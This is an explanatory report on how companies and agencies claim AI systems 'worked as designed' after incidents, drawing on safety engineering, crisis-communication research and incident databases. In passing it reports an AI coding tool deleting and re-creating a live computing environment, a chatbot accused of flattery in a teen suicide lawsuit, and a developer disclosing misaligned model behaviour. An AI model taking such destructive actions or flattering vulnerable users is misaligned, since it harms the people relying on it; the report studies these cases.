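# "The system worked as designed": how companies and agencies explain AI failures, and what this does to learning from them

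## What organisations mean when they say an AI system worked as designed

When an AI system contributes to an accident, a wrongful decision or some other harm, the organisation that built or runs it sometimes says that the system did what its designers intended. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, police handcuffed a student after gun-detection software mistook his empty crisp bag for a possible firearm. Omnilert, the company that sells the software, told CNN that "the process functioned as intended" (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*). Public agencies use similar language. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, of a Tesla running the driver-assistance system Autopilot. The agency's closing report, *Investigation* (2017), identified no "incidents in which the systems did not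 perform as designed".

Neither statement is obviously false. Omnilert designs its software to pass possible threats to a human reviewer, and Tesla had not designed its automatic braking to handle a lorry crossing the road ahead. It is less clear what a parent or a driver should conclude from such statements, and that depends on some words that engineers use more strictly than press offices do.

### The terms

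A specification is the stated or implied description of what a system should do, under which conditions and with what error rate. It may be a long engineering document or a sentence on a sales page. Sometimes nobody has written it down, and the public first hears of it when a spokesperson explains the system's purpose after an incident. A conformance claim is a public statement that, during an incident, a system did what its makers designed or intended it to do.

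A developer builds an AI system or a main part of it, and a deployer puts the system to use and runs it. One organisation can be both. At Kenwood, the developer was Omnilert, the deployer was the county's public school system, and both made the claim. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by sending an alert for staff to check, according to Government Technology. Her claim covered only the alert, while Omnilert's covered a "process" that included the human check.

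In this report, an AI incident is an event in which somebody alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives a slightly narrower definition, covering events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The research site beSpacific lists these harms in full. They range from injury and disrupted infrastructure to violations of rights and damage to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes "use", an event can be an incident even if nothing malfunctioned, so a company that proves its system worked as designed has not proved that no incident took place.

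A system malfunctions when it departs from its specification, so it can cause harm without malfunctioning. Verification means looking for malfunctions by checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification describes what people need and what is safe. A gun detector that alerts staff to every object shaped roughly like a pistol might easily pass verification. Validating it would mean asking how often the object is something harmless, such as a snack, what the staff do after an alert, and whether the school is better off with the alerts.

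Everyday usage is looser. MuckRock's *Omnilert Information Request*, a public-records request about the same software, uses "validation study" for any study of how accurately a program predicts "what it is supposed to predict". An accuracy figure is useful for both jobs but isn't enough for either, because someone still has to decide what rate is good enough.

The error rate is also the easiest part of a specification to forget. After Omnilert's software did not detect the gun in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, the company's representative told CNN that this was "not an issue of malfunction". Omnilert has given the same kind of answer about a false alarm. Both answers can be true, since any detector will make some errors of each kind. But unless the specification states how many of each it allows, it is hard to see how any single error could contradict it.

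### The common wordings

Conformance claims come in several forms, some explicit and some only implied, and the differences in wording carry differences in what the speaker asserts.

"Functioned as intended" is the plainest wording. The speaker asserts that the system's behaviour matched an intention, and often states that intention too. Omnilert's was "to prioritize safety and awareness through rapid human verification". An intention is vaguer than a specification, and many outcomes are compatible with wanting to prioritise safety. Government Technology reported that Omnilert also called the Kenwood alert a "false positive". By the company's own account, then, the system functioned as intended and still produced a wrong output, so the claim gives no assurance about the next output.

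An organisation that says "no defect found" is reporting the result of a search, and the value of that result depends on who looked, what they looked for, and which standard they used. In the Williston case, NHTSA wrote that closing the inquiry "does not constitute a finding by NHTSA that no safety-related defect exists". Anyone who cites the outcome as proof that the car was safe claims more than the agency did.

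An organisation that blames "user error" is saying that a person caused the failure. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report that an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, followed from a decision by the company's own AI coding tool, Kiro, to delete and re-create a computing environment. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual action. This argument is serious because, if it is right, engineers who looked for a flaw in Kiro would be trying to fix the wrong thing. But Amazon also built and ran Kiro and, on the Financial Times' account, employed the user, so the phrase moves the fault from one part of the company to another.

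*Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, instead calls the same event a "malfunction". The entry is AI-generated, and the OECD says it does not represent its official views. The disagreement is only partly about facts. Even if the Financial Times had the facts right, the correct label depends on what Kiro was specified to do. Kiro malfunctioned if its job included leaving a live environment alone, but it conformed if its job was to act within whatever permissions it had.

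Organisations that say a system was "used outside its intended conditions" are claiming that its specification never covered the case. Intended conditions are the roads, users, inputs or settings for which the developer designed the system; in driving, engineers call them the operational design domain. Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that the Nashville school district gave this kind of explanation, attributing the missed gun to the position of the cameras. OpenAI made a much more contested version of the argument in court after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over its chatbot ChatGPT. Its lawyers attributed the harm to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", Futurism reported.

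The items in that list mean different things. A use can break the terms of service and still be easy to foresee, and a company can design for a use that it foresees. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers said that the model had pointed Raine to support resources more than 100 times and that he had disguised his intentions to get past its warnings, while the family accused the company of releasing the model despite concerns about flattery and safety. The lawyers' argument is about whether Raine's use fell outside the intended conditions, while the family's is about whether the product was fit to release, which is a question of validation.

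Finally, organisations may mean that the system was designed to be supervised by a person. The specification then covers both the machine and the human, and the speaker implies that the human failed. NHTSA described Autopilot as requiring the driver's "continual and full attention", and Amazon Web Services told The Stack that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". This explanation is weak if people cannot do the supervising that the design assigns to them. In a later investigation, which it upgraded to an engineering analysis in June 2022, NHTSA set out to understand how Autopilot might add to safety risks by "undermining the effectiveness" of the driver's supervision.

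Companies sometimes say that their AI systems did not behave as intended. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models under a new framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer wants. Two weeks later, an opinion column in the same newspaper, *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026), complained that the industry blames its models for operating within parameters that its own staff set. Here the critic is the one claiming that the systems worked as designed, and the claim is an accusation.

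### Where the claim sits among crisis responses

The crisis communication scholar Timothy Coombs sorts organisations' responses to a crisis into three groups, by how much responsibility the organisation appears to accept. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) applies these groups to AI. In a deny response, the organisation rejects the charge, attacks the accuser or finds a scapegoat. In a diminish response, it offers an excuse or a justification. In a rebuild response, it apologises or pays compensation. *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (Benoit, 1997) divides a similar range of responses into five strategies: denial, evasion of responsibility, reducing the offensiveness of the act, corrective action, and "mortification", which means confessing and asking for forgiveness.

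A conformance claim fits none of these categories neatly. The organisation admits the event, unlike a company that denies everything, but it also denies a fault, which a company making an ordinary excuse need not do. It then usually attributes the event to a person, a condition or chance. Benoit calls these shifting the blame, "defeasibility" (a lack of information or control) and accident. But Benoit classes blame-shifting as denial and the other two as evasion of responsibility, so a statement that opens with "the system worked as designed" can belong to either category, depending on the cause the spokesperson gives.

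Real statements mix the groups further. Omnilert said that it regretted the Kenwood incident, which sounds like the start of a rebuild response, but it expressed regret for the event and not for anything it had done. Amazon denied that AI was to blame and called the disruption "extremely limited", but in the same post it reported new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Popchanovska and colleagues reserve their category Avoidance and Denial for organisations that explicitly reject responsibility, deny harm or refuse to act, or that stay silent or delay. They exclude organisations that dispute specific technical claims while still making corrections, so Amazon's post probably falls outside the category. The rule suits their purpose, but a researcher who counts denials this way will miss conformance claims like Amazon's.

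One part of Coombs's theory makes the appeal of this claim slightly puzzling. He expects audiences to hold an organisation only weakly responsible for an accident caused by technical error, and strongly responsible for one caused by human error. A company should therefore prefer to blame a malfunction rather than an employee, but it gives up that explanation when it says the system worked as designed. The claim makes more sense when the careless person is outside the company, such as a driver, a customer or a member of school staff. It may also make sense because a company that has sold the same software to many schools cannot easily admit a malfunction in one of them without raising doubts about the rest.

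### Judging a claim

Because the wording alone settles so little, four questions are worth putting to any conformance claim.

1. Which specification does the speaker mean, and who wrote it?
2. Was the claim true?
3. What did it leave out?
4. What changed afterwards?

Who wrote the specification matters because a developer, a deployer and a regulator can each hold a system to a different one. A spokesperson who already knows the outcome can then choose among them.

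Usually, only a later record, such as an investigator's report, a court's finding or the system's own logs, can show whether a claim that a system worked as designed is true. *Debunking the myth of denial’s effectiveness in crisis communication* (Coombs, Holladay and Claeys, 2016) makes a related point about denial, which is that researchers assessing its effect on a reputation need to consider later determinations of guilt. A claim that a system worked as designed may be false. If it is true, it may be informative, as when drivers learn from it that their automatic brakes do not handle crossing traffic, or it may be irrelevant, because nobody had asked whether the software ran correctly.

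*Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, published by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, can be used to check what an organisation's explanation leaves out. It says a response typically covers what happened, why it happened, and what the organisation has done or will do to repair the harm and prevent another. One example is Knightscope's response after its security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. Knightscope cited more than 25,000 miles of driving without a reported incident and nearly 30 sensors on each robot. The database's editors accepted this as a response because the company also gave its account of the event and apologised, but they noted that it offered few details about prevention. An organisation that said only that its system worked as designed would do worse by this standard, because it would rule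 out one explanation for the harm without giving another.

It seems unfair to treat Amazon's new peer-review rule as an admission that something was wrong with Kiro, since a company can sensibly guard against user error too. If outsiders treat every fix as an admission, companies have a reason to make fixes quietly or not at all.

The wider case against claims that an AI system worked as designed is that they are common, reduce concern and hinder learning. Each point needs its own evidence, because such claims could be common and reassuring while engineers still fix every problem in private, or rare but damaging when they do occur.

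To show that organisations commonly claim a system worked as designed, a researcher has to count those claims as a share of all incidents, including those after which the organisation made no public statement. Testing whether the claims reduce concern requires experiments, which could find that the claims increase it. People might be more alarmed to hear that a system was meant to do what it did than to hear that it broke, and Benoit warned long before the current AI systems that a company can provoke a backlash by making a serious problem seem trivial.

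The proposition about learning has the clearest theoretical argument. Popchanovska and colleagues describe denial as friction that blocks or delays the feedback regulators, courts and the public need, and postpones actions that would reduce harm. They argue this from safety theory and do not measure it. Their data come from news articles, which seldom mention retraining, engineering fixes or internal reviews. A company that denied a fault in public but corrected it in private would therefore look much like one that corrected nothing.

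## Safety theory: how a system can meet its specification and still cause harm

Engineers who investigate accidents knew long before current AI systems that a machine can do what its designers asked and still hurt people. A claim that a system worked as designed can therefore be true but give little assurance that the system is safe.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Much of the argument comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to the reactor. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling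 water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The water stayed at a low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere through a relief valve.

No component had failed, and a more reliable computer would still have frozen the controls. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a component's behaviour satisfies its specification over time and under given conditions. She treats safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings. Nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in. The same is true of software. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, she points out that the guidance software of the Ariane 4 was safe in that rocket, but reusing it in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion.

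Leveson writes in the same column that she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, and that none involved "erroneous implementation of correct, complete, and safe requirements". The claim is narrower than it sounds because few requirements are complete. An accident caused by a coding mistake is still consistent with it if the requirements also had a gap. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, fits her claim less easily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) attributes the overdoses to a software error and classes the machine as one that failed to perform as designed.

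In a later column in Communications of the ACM, the creators of a safety method based on Leveson's model claim more cautiously that "many, if not most" software-related accidents happened while the software did what its specification required. They also quote the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had spent years on mathematical methods for proving programs correct. In 1996 Hoare conceded that large programs had nearly always failed because of poor requirements analysis or poor management, which his methods did not address. Neither column gives a count that an outsider could check. But the more cautious claim is only that there are many such accidents, and the engineers' case histories do describe many.

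### Safety as control

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control instead of looking for the part that broke. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the analyst starts from a constraint that must always hold, such as that the reactor never contains fresh catalyst without enough cooling. The analyst then maps everyone and everything that helps enforce it, from regulators and managers to operators and software. Each level sends instructions down and needs feedback from below. An accident means that somebody left out a constraint or that the controls failed to enforce it.

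Every controller, human or machine, also relies on an internal model of the process it controls, and Leveson's 2020 column describes errors in that model as the most common cause of unsafe control actions. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its software treated sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, and then acted as it should have after a landing. Leveson lists the loss of the spacecraft among those in which the components operated exactly as the designers had planned.

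After learning that the software met its specification, an investigator using STAMP therefore still has to ask why the specification permitted the dangerous state, who could have noticed, and what information they lacked. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this approach to AI and recommends looking for hazards in the whole system, because reliable components do not make it safe.

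Drawing on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal", meaning inevitable, in some systems. These systems combine interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, with tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly reaches the rest. Popchanovska and colleagues find both features in organisations that use AI, since a model's output can pass through several automated steps into a decision that is hard to reverse.

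If Perrow is right, an organisation might say that its accident was nobody's fault. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) replies that he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, which does make a system more complex. Designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers keep wide gaps between aircraft so that they have time to correct a mistake. An organisation chooses tight coupling when it automates every step between a model's output and an irreversible decision.

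### A standard for hazards without malfunctions

The older of two safety standards for carmakers, the ISO 26262 series, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction, and assumes that the intended function is itself safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added a companion, ISO 21448, for systems that must interpret their surroundings and can behave dangerously even when nothing malfunctions. That standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies".

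These insufficiencies come in two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in what the developer asked for. For example, an incomplete rule about following distance can let a car with adaptive cruise control drive too close to the one ahead. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. Either kind can have no effect until particular circumstances trigger it. ISO notes that such problems are especially relevant to systems that use machine learning.

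A carmaker that follows the standard must do more than show that nothing malfunctioned. It must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising an automated system, but not deliberate abuse. It must also keep monitoring the vehicles once they are on the road. The remaining risk must be acceptable by society's moral standards, which is a different test from whether the developer intended the behaviour. The standard also covers questions about operating limits, such as those in the Williston crash.

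The line between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. People can therefore dispute whether a problem with a car's brakes is a "malfunction", just as they could with Amazon's Kiro.

### Five routes from conformance to harm

The works above give many examples but no common list of the ways a system can meet its specification and still cause harm. The five routes below are this report's own analysis.

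1. The designers leave the hazard out of the specification. *The reactor's programmers had no instruction for a fault that arose just as cooling began.*
2. They assign the hazard to a human monitor. *A car drifts out of its lane while the driver who should be watching is asleep.*
3. They set an error rate, so the specification allows single errors. *A gun detector mistakes a bag of crisps for a pistol, and its total of false alarms stays within the limit.*
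4. They draw the boundary of the "system" so that the failing part lies outside it. *An autopilot hands over control as its certificate requires, and the crew then lose control of the aircraft.*
5. They write a specification vague enough for someone to settle its meaning after the event. *A company names the correct setting for its software once critics have published bad results from the default one.*

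One accident can involve several of these routes. The list is useful mainly because each route calls for a different remedy. For example, engineers can add a missing hazard to a specification, but revising the specification will not prevent a driver from falling asleep.

### What an error rate permits

Suppose a gun detector's specification allows one false alarm per 100,000 people who pass its cameras. Even this seemingly strict limit would allow many false alarms if enough people passed the cameras.

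If the detector checks 1,000,000 passages a day across all the places that use it, a specification of one false alarm per 100,000 passages allows it 10 false alarms a day. If a real gun appears once in 100 days, that rate produces about 1,000 false alarms for each gun. Even if the detector never misses a gun, only one alarm in 1,001 is genuine. A detector with a tenth of the false alarm rate would still raise 100 false alarms per gun. Most alarms are false because guns are so rare, here one in 100 million passages, and no ordinary improvement in the software comes close to offsetting that.

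Suppose the passages come from 500 schools, with 2,000 from each. A single school gets a false alarm about once in 50 days, which may look like an isolated mishap, while the developer sees ten a day. The school also can't easily check whether the detector is staying within its limit. If false alarms occur at random, the chance that a given school gets two or more in a five-day week is slightly under 0.5%, so about two of the 500 schools will have such a week by chance. Checking the limit requires counts from all the schools, which the developer is most likely to have.

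The detector may still be a good purchase. If a reviewer needs one minute to dismiss a false alarm, 1,000 of them take about 17 hours of work per gun, and many schools would accept that. But if the reviewer fails to dismiss one false alarm in a hundred and armed police respond, officers will confront ten unarmed people for every gun. The detector meets its specification in both cases, so whether the specification was a good one depends on what happens after the alarm.

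A stated accident rate has an advantage over a vague promise because people can tell when it has been exceeded. ISO gives the example of deriving an acceptable level of risk from traffic statistics, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres, and then setting a test target to show that the vehicle meets it. If a developer publishes its rate before an incident, outsiders can hold the developer to it.

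### When the specification relies on a person

Designers often deal with a hazard by asking someone to watch for it. After an accident, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over the machine. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

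Her first case is Three Mile Island. Workers had left valves closed after a test, and operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. According to the presidential commission, the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that clogged that night.

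Elish concludes that the system performed as designed and that the fault lay in its design and maintenance. But she also reports that a relief valve jammed open when it should have closed, which would ordinarily be called a malfunction. Even a careful critic of these explanations can find it hard to say what "the system" did.

Blame also depends on where an investigator stops. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer for a beacon called Rozo. The code belonged to a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for how the entry led to the turn, including pilot error, a chart that did not match the computer, poor training and the absence of an international standard. Each fully explains the sequence, so an investigator looking for someone to blame can stop at pilot error, even though preventing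 another crash requires all seven.

People blamed users for harm caused by machines long before computers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, recall that factory owners and machine designers once blamed injuries on workers' misuse, until designers began to build safeguards into the machines. They expect that when a hospital chatbot recommends medicines that should not be taken together, the hospital will similarly blame the nurse whose job was to catch the error. They also note that people make poor backups for automation, because someone who is not actively in control grows complacent and loses track of the situation.

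Elish acknowledges that operators make real mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer. A specification can therefore reasonably rely on a human monitor, but it is defective if the designers never find out whether people can do the monitoring, or find out that they can't and leave the job to them anyway.

### Where the system ends, and who decides

In 2009 Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the flight computers switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control and removed the usual protection against a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, which was the wrong response. When the angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

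Elish explains that, by certification standards, an autopilot functions correctly if it gives the human pilot the specified time to take over. In practice the software, instruments and crew work as one system, but certification covered the software and not how the three interacted. Because regulators had limited certification in this way, the pilot was the only part left that could have malfunctioned.

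Sometimes the specification remains open until somebody complains. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used it to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default setting, it falsely matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But Amazon's own blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the default.

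Amazon's advice may have been technically sound, since a higher threshold should produce fewer false matches. But either setting could be treated as the specification. Amazon could therefore avoid admitting a malfunction, either because the design allowed such errors at the default setting or because the critics had used the product incorrectly by not choosing the stricter one. A buyer could not learn which specification applied until after the test had gone badly.

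### When the system simply does not work

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the system did what its designers wanted. Raji and colleagues challenge that assumption. "Deployed AI systems often do not work", they write, and they criticize scholars and policymakers for debating the ethics of products without first asking whether the products work. They selected 283 cases, dated 2012 to 2021, from a crowdsourced database of more than 800. In each selected case, a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading communication.

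In several of their examples, it would be false to claim that the system met its specification. ScaleFactor, a start-up, advertised AI that could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, human accountants did most of the work, and some customers received books full of errors. The state of Idaho based its formula for limiting disability assistance on records so poor that it had to discard two-thirds of them. Some specifications are impossible to meet. If a person's face holds no information about criminality, software sold to detect criminality from faces cannot do so, however well engineers write the code.

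Raji and colleagues, however, count design failures and missing safety features as "not working", as well as malfunctions. One example is a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence by waving a hand. Its maker, Nest Labs, recalled it after finding that people might switch it off by accident, though the feature may have responded to movement just as its engineers had specified. Raji and colleagues also decline to define functionality as meeting the vendor's claims, because a vendor can choose a specification that does not solve the buyer's problem. They largely agree with Leveson on this point.

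They chose their cases because the technology had failed, so the collection cannot show what share of deployed systems fail. It also ends before the current generation of general-purpose models. But it does give investigators a reason to check whether a system met its specification before trying to explain how a conforming system caused harm. An investigator who accepts the company's claim and starts by looking for flawed requirements may miss an ordinary defect.

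### What a true claim is good for

When a company truthfully reports that its system worked as designed, it helps investigators by ruling out a malfunction. They need not spend months looking for a bad sensor or a coding error. If the plant's owners had blamed a faulty computer for the English reactor accident, they might have bought a new one and loaded it with the same instructions. Learning that the computer had followed its instructions would have led them to examine those instructions.

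Saying that the system worked as designed may also be the fairest thing to say about the people who built it, who may have met every requirement they were given. Leveson distinguishes investigations that assign blame from those that try to prevent the next accident, and the claim can serve both purposes. It helps prevention only if the company also discloses the relevant requirement and explains why that requirement allowed the harm.

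### What "as designed" can mean for a learned model

All of this assumes that a specification exists. The reactor's programmers had a written instruction that anyone could later read, but a learned model gets its behaviour from examples, and its developers usually cannot write down the right output for every input. A gun-detection company, for example, does not write a rule for telling a crumpled crisp bag from a pistol. Kroll and colleagues add that many developers have abandoned traditional requirements engineering, the work of setting out what software must do, because they assume machine learning is an entirely new kind of software.

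A spokesperson who says that such a model worked as designed could mean any of several things.

Training can go to plan and still produce a harmful model if the developers chose a bad objective. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Even a model that predicted costs perfectly would have had this problem. The developers had worried explicitly about bias but still missed it.

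Or the model may have reached its target on a test. The target is a real specification, but a statistical one, with the same limits as the gun detector's error rate. The result also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Kroll and colleagues regard good benchmark results as necessary but not as proof of safety, because they describe a component and not how it is used.

Third, the spokesperson may mean that the output fitted a written account of how the model should behave, such as the behaviour standards that some chatbot developers publish. Lastly, the spokesperson may mean only that the software around the model worked: the threshold was at its usual setting, the filter ran, and the alert reached the reviewer.

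What "worked as designed" can mean also depends on the type of model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) contrasts a simple linear model that people can interpret, an agent that keeps adapting, and an opaque generative model, and argues that the same step of a safety analysis can require different considerations for each. An engineer can compare the linear model's formula with its specification line by line, but may have little to compare for the generative model except samples of its output. The later column in Communications of the ACM leaves open how anyone will assure that AI components meet their safety requirements.

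The vehicle standard allows the most permissive reading. ISO defines intended behaviour as what the developer considers normal, "considering capability limitations" of the technology. A developer could stretch this definition to include almost any known weakness of a learned model, since a model that often confuses two objects is behaving normally when it does so again. ISO guards against this by also requiring that the remaining risk be reasonable, but a press statement doesn't have to meet that requirement.

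Even when developers cannot specify a model's individual outputs, they can specify how often it may be wrong, who checks its output, how long that person has, and which actions are forbidden until an alert has been checked. A school that buys a gun detector cannot say in advance which harmless objects will set it off, but it can require a named person to look at the picture before any armed officer approaches a pupil.

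## Incident databases and studies of company statements: how often organisations respond, and how

The largest studies of what organisations do after AI incidents count investigations, apologies, lawsuits and denials, but they have no separate category for claims that the system worked as designed. They therefore don't directly show how common those claims are. They do show how often organisations say anything in public, which sets a rough upper limit on how often they make such claims publicly.

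### Three databases built from news reports

Most of the evidence comes from three public databases. The founders of the AI Incident Database took the idea from aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and write shared records that the whole industry learns from. Their database relies instead on news articles that people submit through a web form and editors check.

Volunteers maintain the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. They summarise each event, list the system's developer, deployer and purpose, and link to press coverage. The OECD's monitor, which labelled Amazon's outage a "malfunction", groups news articles from around the world in near real time. It covers hazards (events that could have led to harm) as well as incidents.

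*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them, so a percentage calculated across all three databases mostly reflects the OECD monitor's data.

An event usually has to interest a journalist before it can enter any of these collections. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many involving large, English-speaking companies. Chance also affects what gets recorded, because a few people submit a large share of the articles in the AI Incident Database. One of them told Richards, Benn and Zilka (*From Incidents to Insights*, 2025) that they stopped looking for more coverage of an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. A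 database may therefore lack a company's statement because the company made none, no journalist quoted it, or nobody submitted the article that did.

Organisations seldom report their own incidents. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository by source of disclosure, among other things. It finds that developers, and the companies and government bodies that adopt their systems, report too little, so incidents known only to insiders are missing or under-represented. A chatbot that insults its users will probably get into a database, but a model that misjudges loan applications may go unnoticed by outsiders, in which case its owner never has to explain the errors in public.

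### What the 288 denials mean

Popchanovska and colleagues made the broadest attempt to classify responses. They represented each of 9,705 entries from the three databases by only the first news article linked to it. They did not remove duplicates across databases, so one event can count up to three times.

GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, extracted the steps taken after the incident from each article. It found none in 2,803 articles, and a formatting problem lost nine more, which left 6,893 entries. The model then gave each entry up to five of 32 labels, which were grouped into eight categories. Four categories came from an earlier taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, compiled from published frameworks. Popchanovska and colleagues added the other four based on actual incidents: restrictions on a system, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and Avoidance and Denial.

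The model assigned 23,994 labels, of which 288 (1.2%) were for denial. The most common label, for investigating an incident, appeared 2,250 times.

The 1.2% is a share of labels, and most entries have several, so it understates the share of entries. No entry can receive the same label twice, so the 288 labels belong to 288 different entries, which make up 4.2% of those classified and 3.0% of all 9,705.

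None of these figures measures the rate of conformance claims, first because the taxonomy has no label for them. Omnilert's remark that its process "functioned as intended" could be labelled as denial, labelled as something else or left unlabelled, and the written rules do not settle which. The rules probably exclude Amazon's post about its outage from the denial label, since it disputed technical claims while announcing fixes. But under the same rules, a company that publicly denies responsibility and also makes a partial fix should get both a denial label and a label for the fix, and a conformance claim may or may not be read as denying responsibility.

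The rules had no effect on the labels, because GPT-5-mini's instructions listed only the label names, without definitions. Two human annotators used the same list to check a sample of 300 entries. At least one of them applied the denial label to 42 entries, but they agreed on only 20. The model applied it to 25, of which one annotator accepted 15 and the other 23. Popchanovska and colleagues themselves point out an entry that received the label because an executive had answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you," a reply that may be dismissive but does not deny anything.

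The extraction step may also have missed some claims before sorting. The model was instructed to extract any "explicit step taken after the incident". A spokesperson who says only that the system worked as designed has arguably taken no step, so the model could reasonably have left that statement out.

Popchanovska and colleagues tested the extraction on a random sample of 100 articles, from which the model had drawn 375 statements. A second language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each statement with its article and judged 325 of them, or 87%, faithful. It also agreed with all 26 decisions that an article reported no response. Most of the errors omitted a hedge or an attribution, as would happen if "the company said it had fixed the fault" became "the company fixed the fault". Such omissions matter little in a count of lawsuits but much more in a count of conformance claims, where the researcher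 needs to know who vouched for the system.

The figure for avoidance and denial is probably too low, because silence and delay rarely lead to news articles. Internal repairs seldom do either, so an entry that records a denial and no fix shows only that the first linked article didn't mention a fix.

### Why official responses are so rare

Richards and colleagues studied only the AI Incident Database, which in March 2025 held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Since 2023 its editors had been tagging reports that contained a response from the developer or deployer. The 163 tagged reports covered 48 incidents, or 5% of all incidents in the database.

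Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition, which requires a "public official response" from an organisation or person allegedly responsible. Many recorded the actions of victims, parents or lawmakers. For instance, after fake nude images of girls circulated at a New Jersey high school, editors tagged 21 reports on the case, although nobody had identified the developer or the deployer. Other tagged reports contained a company's answers to questions from a journalist or regulator.

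Those remarks probably contain most conformance claims. Richards and colleagues say that organisations often used them to blame a third party or the user. After researchers at a hospital found that a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice". Omnilert's statement about Kenwood High School also reached the public through the press. The database's definition suits editors who want full accounts from companies, but a researcher who used it to find conformance claims would discard most of the evidence.

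Only five reports were official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The paper's results section gives this as "5 out of the 64 reports", but its discussion gives five out of 163. The second total must be right, because 97% of reports did not meet the definition, and with a total of 64 the figure would be 92%.

The official responses include Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release; Knightscope's report on the robot that hit a toddler; and Google's statement after its Gemini model drew racially diverse Nazis. According to Richards and colleagues, the companies had little scope to deny what had happened. They all promised to learn and improve, but none said what it had learned or would do differently. Google's statement comes closest to a conformance claim, because it defends the design while admitting that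 the output was wrong. Google said that generating a wide range of people was generally good but was "missing the mark" here.

Richards and colleagues also found that incidents were less likely to receive a response when the same organisation had built and deployed the system. These incidents made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with a tagged response. This is surprising, because such an organisation has all the technical information and no supplier or client to blame.

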